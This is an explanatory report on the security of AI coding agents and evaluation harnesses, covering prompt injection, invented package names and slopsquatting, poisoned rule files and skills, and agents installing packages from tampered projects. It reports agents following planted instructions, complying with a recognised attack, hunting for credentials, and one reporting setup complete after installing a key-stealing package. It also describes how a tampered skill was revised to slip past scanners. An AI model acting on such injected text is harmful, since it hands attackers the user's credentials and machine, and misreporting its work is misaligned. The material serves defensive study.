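# Security of AI coding agents and evaluation harnesses: why attackers target them and what the public cases show

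## Why coding agents and evaluation harnesses attract attackers

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is a program in which an AI model reads a software project, edits files, runs commands and installs packages for a user. An evaluation harness is software that gives an AI model test tasks, runs the model's code in a controlled environment and scores the result. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers use harnesses to find out what a model can do. In both, a model proposes actions and ordinary software carries them out, usually on a machine that holds credentials for other systems. An attacker who controls what the agent or harness reads or installs can therefore often act with its access.

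AI agents have quickly become common. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used them at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. Including less frequent users, the share was 59%, almost double the 2025 share of all users. These figures cover agents for any kind of work, not only programming. Our World in Data notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Use has probably risen, but its exact level is less certain.

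### One task for a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button that exports invoices as a spreadsheet. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, splits this kind of work into stages. At each stage the agent trusts somebody, meaning that it acts on what they supply without checking it.

A coding agent first collects the developer's request, then any instruction file (a file in the project or on the machine that the agent reads at the start of its work and follows), then whatever source code, bug reports and settings seem relevant. Some agents add notes from earlier sessions. The agent framework, the software that gives the model tools and controls which commands need approval, combines all of this into one block of text and sends it to the model. Anyone who wrote part of those files therefore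 has some influence over what the model does. The agent normally runs with the developer's own privileges, so it can open files well outside the project.

The agent then plans the work. Few programmers write a spreadsheet exporter from scratch. Instead, they download one by name from a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The model may take the name from the project's documentation or produce it from what it learned in training. Either way, the agent relies on the package existing under that name and on its publisher being honest.

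Installing the package is the most dangerous step in an otherwise routine job because the package can carry an install script, which runs automatically before the project has used any part of the package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that no mainstream package manager treats installation as a security-sensitive operation. A person typing the install command might look twice at the package's name, but no person does this when an agent runs the command. The script can access whatever the developer can, including credentials, which are keys, tokens and passwords that let their holder act as a person or service. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) lists what needs protection, including the developer's machine, the project's shared repository on a site such as GitHub, and the account with the model provider. Malicious code could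 steal that account's keys or use its model on someone else's behalf.

The agent then runs the program and its tests. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents follow. The model receives the accumulated text and returns either a tool request or a final answer. If it returns a request, the framework carries it out, appends the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Error messages and logs enter the text in the same way, so a stranger's package can add text to the model's input just by failing with an error message.

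Finally, the agent reports back, often with a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared project. The next stage is the release pipeline, the automated system that builds software and publishes new versions to users. The pipeline needs its own credentials to publish, and some agents can edit its configuration or start it.

The settings determine how much of this a person sees. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where the tool only suggests the next few words of code, to L5, where the agent starts maintenance work unprompted. They put the first important security change at L3, where the agent starts running commands and a person approves the risky ones. The second comes at L4, where the person reviews only the finished result, by which time any bad package will already have run. The same product can run at different levels at different times,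 such as L2 in the morning and L4 overnight.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from text

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model treats it as an instruction. In a chatbot, it usually leads to a bad answer that the user can ignore, but a coding agent can respond to the same text by running commands.

Choi and colleagues give a compact account of the fault. They write a call to the model as $LLM(I, D)$, where $I$ stands for the instructions from the agent's developer and its user, and $D$ for the data that the agent gathers along the way. Some of that data is trustworthy, such as a sender's address that the mail system fills in; call it $D_T$. The rest, $D_U$, is whatever outsiders wrote, such as the body of the email. An attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part, and the injection succeeds when

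$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

The model responds almost as if the attacker's text had come from the user. Nothing inside the model prevents this, because it receives $I$ and $D$ as a single sequence.

Older software could also mistake data for instructions, but engineers have largely solved that problem. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, and databases can accept a command separately from the user's input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can wrap untrusted text in markers and train the model to respect them, but training does not guarantee that it will, and persistent attackers have repeatedly got around both markers and filters. The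 paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it.

Separating instructions from data is even harder in software projects, because their documentation legitimately contains instructions. A setup file says which packages to install, and an agent that refused to follow it would be of little use. Jha and colleagues consider the line between instruction and data "inherently ambiguous" in this setting. A filter therefore has to determine whether the agent should follow an instruction, as well as detect that the text contains one.

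The position paper conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always evade model-level defences. It also concedes that these defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction injection succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time against the best agent defences they tried. Jha and colleagues suspect that such results overstate how well the defences work, citing an analysis that criticises the usual tests for using isolated attacks that do not adapt.

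Choi and colleagues also found a way past the same defences that involves no foreign instruction. Here the attacker's text passes for trusted data:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

In this type of attack, the agent keeps doing the user's task but relies on forged facts. In one demonstration, a comment on a public bug report appeared to the model to come from the project's maintainer, which could lead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run harmful commands. Attacks of this type succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had nearly eliminated the ordinary kind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Even if a defence perfectly separated instructions from data, the agent would still be unsure who wrote what.

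### One test in an evaluation harness

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. It is a convenient example because several other testers build on it. A single test in Inspect might require a model to repair a faulty program.

The operator first loads the evaluation, which someone else often wrote. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. Each test consists of a task, some files, an expected answer and a scoring method. Loading an evaluation requires trust. *Security Audit*, Inspect Evals' checklist for vetting outside evaluations, warns that an evaluation's own code runs with the user's privileges and outside any sandbox. It also flags data files on personal websites or shared drives, because their owners can change the contents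 later.

The harness then prepares a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what code can reach. By default this is a container, which has its own file system but shares the core of the host's operating system. According to the AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, the configuration that Inspect generates cuts off network access. A custom configuration replaces this one entirely, so the container can reach the internet unless the evaluation author turns off access again. The default container image also has a label that can be reassigned, so the same name can later bring in different software.

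The harness sends the task to the model, usually over the internet to a provider. This requires an API key, a credential that identifies the paying customer. The AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* tells the operator to set the key on the machine that runs the evaluation. The instructions for Inspect Evals' *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of cybersecurity tests, suggest keeping it in a settings file in the working folder for convenience. Some teams route their calls through LiteLLM, an intermediary that offers one interface to many providers and can hold the keys for all of them.

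Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the output. The AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this as a security advantage because the harness starts everything that happens inside the sandbox. It also raises the possibility that an agent in the sandbox could one day attack the harness through the output it sends back. According to the documentation, operators should assume that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside the container.

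Scoring comes last. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of coding tests that follows this pattern, the benchmark adds the hidden tests to the sandbox only after the agent has stopped, and the score is the share of them that the agent's code passes. But the grader has to run that code, and *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) found that in most common frameworks the grader still relies on results from an environment that the agent's code controls.

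### What makes them worth attacking

The first reason is the credentials on a developer's machine, which may include keys to cloud accounts, private code and the package registries where the developer publishes. An attacker with a publishing key can send malicious code to everyone who installs that developer's package, which is rarely possible from an ordinary office computer. Some of those users will have publishing keys too.

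Attackers can also easily put content in front of a coding agent. Anyone can file a bug report, upload a package, or publish a skill or plugin, an add-on of instructions and code that extends what the agent can do. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. It cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. Users are asked for permission, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of these add-ons that identified the approval as a structural weakness, because users grant it once and it lasts indefinitely.

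The obvious safeguard is for users to review each step, but they have good reason to switch this off because an agent that stops for permission every minute saves little time. People also approve prompts they don't understand. The position paper on agent security lists this failure among the basic things a design must allow for.

Attackers can also reuse the same attack widely, because thousands of machines run the same few agents with the same defaults, read the same kinds of instruction file and install from the same registries. Liu and colleagues tested this by placing 314 attack texts in rule files that coding agents load automatically. They then gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal tasks on five codebases and recorded the commands that ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. The rates were similar for TypeScript and Python projects, and the attacks worked with several different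 underlying models. The experiment used 2025 versions of both products and models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents on sale now. The attacks' portability is the more durable finding, because it came from a way of handling text that the products shared.

Evaluators are converging on shared software in the same way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect, and METR, which measures what models can do unaided, built its platform on Inspect. With shared software, one fix protects everyone who updates, but an insecure default or compromised component can also turn up in several of the organisations that governments and AI companies rely on for independent testing.

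Harnesses attract attackers partly because testers often work on models before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes what testers may be given: API credentials, evaluation data and results, and, at the deepest level of access, the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Its list of seven risks, drawn up with the help of 39 experts, includes model theft, stolen credentials and access that stays open after a contract ends. Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats are hypothetical, and their real-world examples come mostly from outside third-party testing, so the list is better evidence of what testers hold than of how often attackers have stolen it.

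A private test set is valuable because nobody has seen the answers, and a leak can spoil it without leaving a trace on any machine. The scores matter too. Houlamy and colleagues observe that companies use them to decide which model to deploy and researchers use them to direct further work. An attacker who can change a score may be able to influence those decisions without stealing anything.

Houlamy and colleagues call evaluation "adversarial measurement" because the model under test can tamper with the evaluation itself. AISI increasingly tests whether agents can escape their sandboxes, so a harness may have to deliberately run hostile code on infrastructure that also holds real keys.

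### Three roles for an agent in an attack

Reports of "AI agent attacks" group together events that have little in common technically. Asking what the agent was doing at the time helps distinguish them.

An attacker with no access to a machine can compromise it by planting text or a package that an agent running there will pick up. The agent then carries out the harmful actions with its own privileges. The rule-file experiment worked this way, as did the first stage of the Cline compromise of February 2026.

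Sometimes an agent or harness matters to an attacker only because keys are stored there. Malicious code arrives by an ordinary route and copies the keys it finds, or an intruder breaks into a service that stores them. Neither attack requires the model to misbehave or even to be running. The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 and the Braintrust breach of May 2026 are examples, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have protected the keys in either case.

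Attackers also use agents as tools. Some use their own subscriptions. Hurel and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and network intrusion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. Others use the victim's copy of an agent, as in the Nx compromise of the same month. Agents are attractive for this because they can adapt to problems that the author of conventional malware would have to foresee. When Liu and colleagues' injected text told an assistant to find cloud credentials, the assistant began by searching the entire disk, found this slow and narrowed the search to the user's home folder.

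One incident can involve more than one role. In the rule-file experiment, the planted text got in through the agent and then directed the agent's actions. The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 fits none of the three roles because no outside attacker was directing it.

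## Package names that models invent, and who registers them

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Without a tool for looking names up, it can't check whether the package exists. Package names follow loose conventions, so a model can easily produce a plausible name that belongs to no package. Researchers call this package hallucination. On its own it is a nuisance, because the agent requests the package from the registry, gets an error and tries something else.

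Invented package names become a security problem because PyPI and npm generally give an unclaimed name to whoever registers it first. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone who knows which names a model tends to invent publishes malicious code under one of them. The next user whose model makes the same mistake gets the attacker's package instead of an error, and its install script may run immediately. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on people mistyping a name, whereas slopsquatting relies on a model's mistake, which the model can repeat for everyone who asks a similar question.

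### Where the names come from

Python libraries often have one name for installation and another for use in code. Programmers install the image library OpenCV as opencv-python, for example, but load it as cv2. A model that confuses the two may try to install a package that never existed. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Google's Protocol Buffers library, where a model turned the name used in code into a package name that PyPI did not have.

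Models also invent package names by blending real ones. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces one blend of two JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, to a batch of 47 model-written skills that a developer published in October 2025. Other developers copied the skills, and one translated them into Japanese. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained instructions for agents to run the package, which did not exist.

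Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, then claimed the name with an empty package and tracked its downloads. An unused package usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. This one kept getting between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes them to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although download counts don't identify who or what downloaded the package. Aikido also describes an earlier experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, and it was downloaded over 30,000 times in three months.

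Nobody was harmed in either case. But Eriksen's case shows that if a model invents a name once and it ends up in a skill file, every agent that loads the file gets that name, including agents whose own models would never have invented it.

### How often models do it

*We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is the standard measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names each came from only one model. All 16 models are now at least two years old, so these figures are out of date.

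Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest. Each model answered each question once, in April 2026, producing 199,840 answers in total. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version (November 2026), which replaces all earlier ones.

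| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the next because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Churilov had also set it to minimal reasoning to save money, so it is hard to rank against the other models.

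GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model of 2024, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. The lowest rate has therefore barely changed in two years, even though models have become better at coding. The large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model tested. Churilov warns that smaller open models, which many people still run, may be no better than the open models of 2024.

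The five models have 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names, and derived others by applying the same naming conventions too broadly. These shared names are the most useful to an attacker, because one registration could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models. They account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names in the data, or 42%.

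An outsider could not register all of them. Four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to another organisation. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names from an earlier, longer list open to registration, but did not say which. Churilov has not produced a new estimate for the current list.

### Checking the names against the live registries

It is hard to establish that a package does not exist, because people register new ones every day. The first three versions of the paper compared names with fixed lists from 2025. For the fourth, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly, using two independent methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the results agreed.

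Six months had passed since the models gave their answers, so Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. This separated packages that already existed when the model named them from names that the model had invented and somebody had registered later.

The new checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct lines of code that used a library's import name, such as cv2. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The list of shared names shrank from a reported 127 to 104, again mostly because of import names.

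The count of invented names probably still includes some correct code, because the table Churilov used to recognise import names covers only about 1,157 common ones. The method also misses several ways of installing packages, so it can leave out some inventions. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better than they are.

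### Who registers them

A mistake also gave Churilov a chance to see whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, but the next day accidentally uploaded it to the project's public repository, where it stayed available until 7 November. If publication attracts attackers, they should have registered more of the listed names than of comparable unlisted ones.

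Before checking any registry, Churilov decided to compare published names that all five models had invented with unpublished names that exactly four had invented. Matching the groups for length and frequency left 87 published and 101 unpublished names. None of the published names had been registered, compared with two of the unpublished ones. The difference in registration rates, published minus unpublished, was −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5.

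This is decent evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one, because by Churilov's own calculation the test could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one person made a public copy of the repository. A list that circulated widely among criminals could have a very different effect.

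People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. They took 1 of the 104 names on the published list (1.0%) and 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%). One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including the one from the published list. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Some may belong to researchers or defenders, who also reserve names, and some to developers who just liked the name.

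At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Thirteen were on npm, which now holds those names with placeholder packages, and ten were on PyPI. It isn't clear whether attackers picked the names because models suggested them, or models learned the names because the malicious packages once existed.

Security companies have described larger campaigns as slopsquatting, but with less evidence. In October 2025 Koi Security reported PhantomRaven, 126 malicious npm packages that stole developers' credentials and had more than 86,000 downloads. According to Koi, the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, and victims installed the packages on the advice of AI, but its report includes no test in which a model suggests one of them. Several of the names are real plugin names with the beginning cut off, which a person could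 also type by mistake. Many others contain the names of companies such as Airbnb and GitLab, which would fit an older trick of imitating a company's internal packages.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages in three later waves. An update to their article reports an allegation that a known security researcher had produced the packages as an experiment. Attackers can also register packages in bulk without relying on AI mistakes. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes an attacker who appears to have generated names automatically from a few recurring terms, and does not mention names invented by models.

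### A rough estimate of the exposure

Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model's package mention leads to a malicious package:

$$E = h \times r \times m$$

Here $h$ is the share of package mentions that are invented, $r$ the share of invented names that somebody registers within six months, and $m$ the share of those registrations that are malicious. $h$ is between 0.036 and 0.050, and $r$ is 25/2,282, or about 0.011. The product $hr$ implies that one package mention in every 1,800 to 2,500 is an invented name that somebody registers within six months.

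The third number, $m$, is largely unknown. It is 1/25 if the one confirmed case was the only malicious package, and 23/25 if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too. The estimate therefore runs from about one mention in 63,000 to one in 2,000. A company whose agents mention 10,000 packages a month would encounter a malicious one between twice a year and five times a month.

This wide range depends on doubtful assumptions. The formula treats all invented names as equally common, but the 104 shared names averaged 26 mentions each in the data, while the others averaged fewer than two. Only one of the 25 registrations was of a shared name, and that package was empty, so the real exposure in those six months was probably towards the low end of the range. A single attacker who registered a few of the most common names could raise the exposure sharply.

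The formula also assumes that a malicious package is available throughout the period. But among the unpublished names, half the registrations came more than 89 days in, and registries remove malware when they find it. The formula also leaves out malicious packages that already existed when the model answered. A package that a model mentions may not be installed. Churilov tested models without tools, whereas an agent that can search the registry may notice its mistake, and a developer may question an unfamiliar name.

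Checking that a package exists would stop an agent from using a name that is still unclaimed. Liu, Liu and colleagues go further by restricting the package names a model can write in installation commands to an approved list. This cut the rate of invented names to zero on all five models they tested and added at most 0.3 seconds per answer. But if the list is a copy of the registry, a malicious package appears on it as soon as the attacker registers the name.

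Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found this problem in small models that people can run on their own computers. Their detector flagged 179 package suggestions as suspicious, and about half of them named packages that already existed on PyPI. It flagged those for features such as a missing link to source code, so some may be harmless. Many of their questions were also written to provoke mistakes. The result still shows that a package's existence is weak evidence that it is safe.

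### Steering an agent to a chosen package

A slopsquatter has to wait for a model to invent a package name, but an attacker who can insert text into an agent's instructions may be able to choose the package. Two research groups tested this in the laboratory in 2026, and both call the result package hallucination. The term fits loosely, because the model is following a planted instruction rather than inventing a name. Training models to remember package names better would therefore not necessarily help.

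*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies instruction files, which many developers download ready-made. The researchers added text to these files intended to make an agent replace a well-known Python library with a lookalike. They kept the lookalikes, which were harmless, on a private copy of PyPI. They switched off all requests for confirmation, so the results apply to agents working unattended.

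In the main experiment, five open models worked in the agent framework OpenHands on tasks that required writing a new file. On average, the agents put the wrong package into their code in 79% of the tasks where they would otherwise have used the right one. In 68%, the finished program also ran and executed the lookalike. These conditions favour the attacker, because Wang and colleagues had refined the text against the same model and framework they then attacked.

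They next tested text refined on one open model against commercial products. Cursor used the wrong package in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the library and the model. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most resistant, using it in 31% to 59%. Its resistance was uneven across its 87 tasks with the numerical library NumPy. In 16 tasks, it recognised the attack and refused. In 33, it wrote the lookalike into its code, found that it was not installed and went back to the real library. In three, it recognised the attack but complied anyway because the instruction came from a file it treated as authoritative.

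More capable models were generally easier to steer within the same framework. Wang and colleagues think this is because these models follow instructions more faithfully. Widely used libraries were harder to replace, perhaps because models have seen them often in training.

The attack was much weaker in large existing projects, where the wrong package appeared in only 19% of tasks. In these projects, the planted text made up a smaller part of what the model read. This test covered just 43 tasks, but much professional programming is more like working in a large project than writing a single new file. The headline average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in an established codebase.

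Wang and colleagues also gave five prompt-injection detectors 100 clean instruction files and 100 tampered ones.

| Detector | Tampered files missed | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

PIShield has the best balance, but in practice its false alarms would far outnumber real ones. If attackers had tampered with one file in a hundred, it would flag about 14 clean files for every tampered file it caught.

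In the second laboratory study, *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) edited a skill so that models would favour a package the researchers had chosen, then counted how often its name appeared in the resulting code or installation advice. They tested five open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The rate ranged from 21% to 100%, depending on the model and the questions. Nothing was installed, so these figures cover only the first step of an attack.

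These rates are also close to an upper limit, because the researchers designed their method to maximise success without trying to conceal the attack. When they heavily obscured the package name or left it out of the skill, the rate fell to zero. The successful attacks therefore left a package name in the skill that a reviewer could look up.

Two of eight automated scanners caught the tampered skills. Of the three that check a skill's text for known patterns, two passed the skills and one rated them low-risk. The two that caught them were one of four tools that use an AI model and a commercial product that runs the skill in a sandbox. After the researchers revised a skill in response to those two scanners' reports, the AI tool raised no issue and the commercial product downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still worked in 66% of cases, down from 90%.

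### PromptMink, a real campaign

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a malware campaign on the public registry npm. The attackers published two layers of packages for cryptocurrency developers. Packages in the first layer offered working functions and contained no malicious code, but they depended on packages in the second layer, which stole credentials and, in later versions, whole projects. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers published the same code under another name and made the first layer depend on that instead, so the packages that developers saw kept their reputation. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

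Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, based on the attackers' choice of targets, their hosting and server layout, their patience, and overlaps with other campaigns that researchers have tied to the group. This evidence is circumstantial, as it usually is for attributions, but a second company, Panther, confirmed the overlap with another North Korean campaign. Panther also found nine new packages in the first eight days of May 2026.

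The evidence for a link to coding agents consists of two cases. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that one of the first-layer packages had supplied a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February somebody added the same package to an automated trading program, in a change that lists Claude Opus as co-author. Installing the package also installed the malware, which exposed users' wallets.

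Pezo thinks the attackers wrote the packages' documentation for agents, because it contains long, boastful claims about how well the packages perform their tasks. Such claims may well persuade agents, but they may also persuade people. The record of the February change shows that Claude helped add the package, but not whether Claude chose it or the developer asked for it by name.

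## What coding agents install when a project's instructions are tampered with

Most software projects come with setup instructions. A README file explains how to install the program, and a dependency file lists the packages it needs, sometimes with exact versions. A developer can ask a coding agent to set up an unfamiliar project by following these files. An attacker who edits the files can change what the agent installs, and the edit can pass for ordinary documentation because it contains nothing addressed to an AI.

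In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (July 2026), Aadesh Bagmar and Pushkar Saraf tested how agents respond to such edits. They built small Python projects with working code and tampered with something in each one. Without mentioning security, they then asked agents to read the project's files, install what it needed and check that it loaded.

### Three tests of a safe installation

Bagmar and Saraf set three tests for every package an agent installs. It must come from a trusted source, it must be the package the developer intended, and its version must have no known unpatched security flaw. A genuine library from the official registry still fails if the project specifies an old release with a published flaw, and a package with the right name fails if it comes from an attacker's server.

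The experiment had twelve scenarios in five classes. Six scenarios used a wrong package name, and three used an untrusted source. The other three classes had one scenario each: a version with a known flaw, a build setting that redirected downloads, and an error message that recommended an unrelated package.

The scenarios tested nine pairings of agent framework and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, while Copilot CLI ran Opus and Sonnet. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor ran on its default setting, which picks a model for each request. In most scenarios, each pairing set up a single project ten times. The known-flaw scenario and four of the name scenarios instead used ten packages each, with three runs per package.

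The researchers credited an agent with catching an attack only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. In most scenarios, they checked which packages and versions had been installed and where they came from. In the four name scenarios with ten packages, they counted the install command itself, because nobody had registered the wrong names and the command could not succeed. The agents also set up a few untampered projects and raised no false alarms, so the detections below do not come from agents that flag every project.

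### What the agents caught and missed

The totals below add up the runs of all nine pairings. One source scenario appears twice because the researchers tested it once with a registry on the developer's own machine and once with a registry on the internet.

| What was wrong | Test it failed | Caught, all pairings | Worst to best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | Intended package | 268 of 270 | 29 to 30 of 30 |
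| Misspelling in the dependency file | Intended package | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 |
| Name with altered punctuation | Intended package | 217 of 270 | 2 to 30 of 30 |
| Misspelling with a cover story | Intended package | 234 of 270 | 13 to 30 of 30 |
| Two files that disagree on a name | Intended package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| 377 misspellings in one file | Intended package | 44 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
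| Error message recommending a package | Intended package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Private registry with a fake update of a public package | Trusted source | 55 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | Trusted source | 17 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | Trusted source | 30 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry named only in the dependency file | Trusted source | 25 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
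| Build setting that redirects downloads | Trusted source | 30 of 90 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| Version with a known flaw | Safe version | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |

Agents almost always corrected obvious misspellings, which have long worked well against people. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models learned these tricks from security advisories in their training data. Names that differ from the real one only by a hyphen or a dot were harder to catch. Cursor tried to install them in 28 of 30 runs, and each of the ten names got past at least one pairing of agent and model. Using a larger model did not reliably help. Under Claude Code, the small Haiku caught 23 of 30 and the mid-sized Sonnet caught 19. A file full of mistakes did not make agents more cautious either. Three pairings missed the problem in all ten runs with the 377 misspellings.

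Opus under Claude Code caught every attack that used an untrusted source, in every run. The other eight pairings of model and agent together caught the registry on the same machine in 7 of 80 runs. Companies routinely add a second registry for their private packages, and the option that does this appears in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, so the models probably learned to treat it as normal configuration.

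The run records show that Opus downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, opened it, and found code that searched for keys and sent them elsewhere. Sonnet installed the same package and reported that setup was complete. Haiku often quoted the setting that redirected downloads but took it for a company's internal infrastructure, so reading the project's files carefully was not enough on its own to catch the tampering.

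The claim in the paper's abstract that agents miss source attacks "almost everywhere" is slightly too strong. Three pairings caught the registry on the internet every time, and five caught the fake update every time. But some agents avoided the fake update only because they split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts, so the second result may have less to do with security than it appears to.

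No pairing refused a version with a known flaw in any of its 30 runs, even though the models could describe these flaws when asked directly. But when the researchers later repeated the test with a single package, Sonnet refused it in 2 of 10 runs without any extra instruction.

Most scenarios had just one variant, so a different package or web address might have changed the result. With only ten runs, a pairing that caught an attack in 6 could have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. Only the large gaps in the results are convincing. The researchers collected the data in June 2026, and providers can change a model without changing its name.

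The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents are worse at this than people. People get package names wrong too. An outdated package called sklearn still had about 1.8 million downloads in a month, despite a notice on it to install scikit-learn instead.

The same weakness appeared outside Python in a smaller test with npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed packages from untrusted registries without comment. Opus refused only when an npm package came from a server on the internet. When the registry was on the same machine, Opus installed the package and warned afterwards, although it had refused the equivalent Python package every time.

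### The same model under two frameworks

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether Opus did well under Claude Code simply because it is a capable model. They ran it under Copilot CLI on an identical copy of the project, with the registry on the same machine. Opus caught the attack in 9 of 30 runs under Copilot CLI, compared with 10 of 10 under Claude Code. If the framework made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 9,000 experiments.

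Other attacks reversed the order, as the results for the same models show.

| Model and attack | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, untrusted registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, untrusted registry on the internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, build setting that redirects downloads | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, altered punctuation and cover stories | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

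Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, but neither framework consistently does better. To learn how safely its agent installs packages, a company therefore has to test the combination of model and framework it uses. Knowing which model the agent runs, or how that model did in another company's product, isn't enough.

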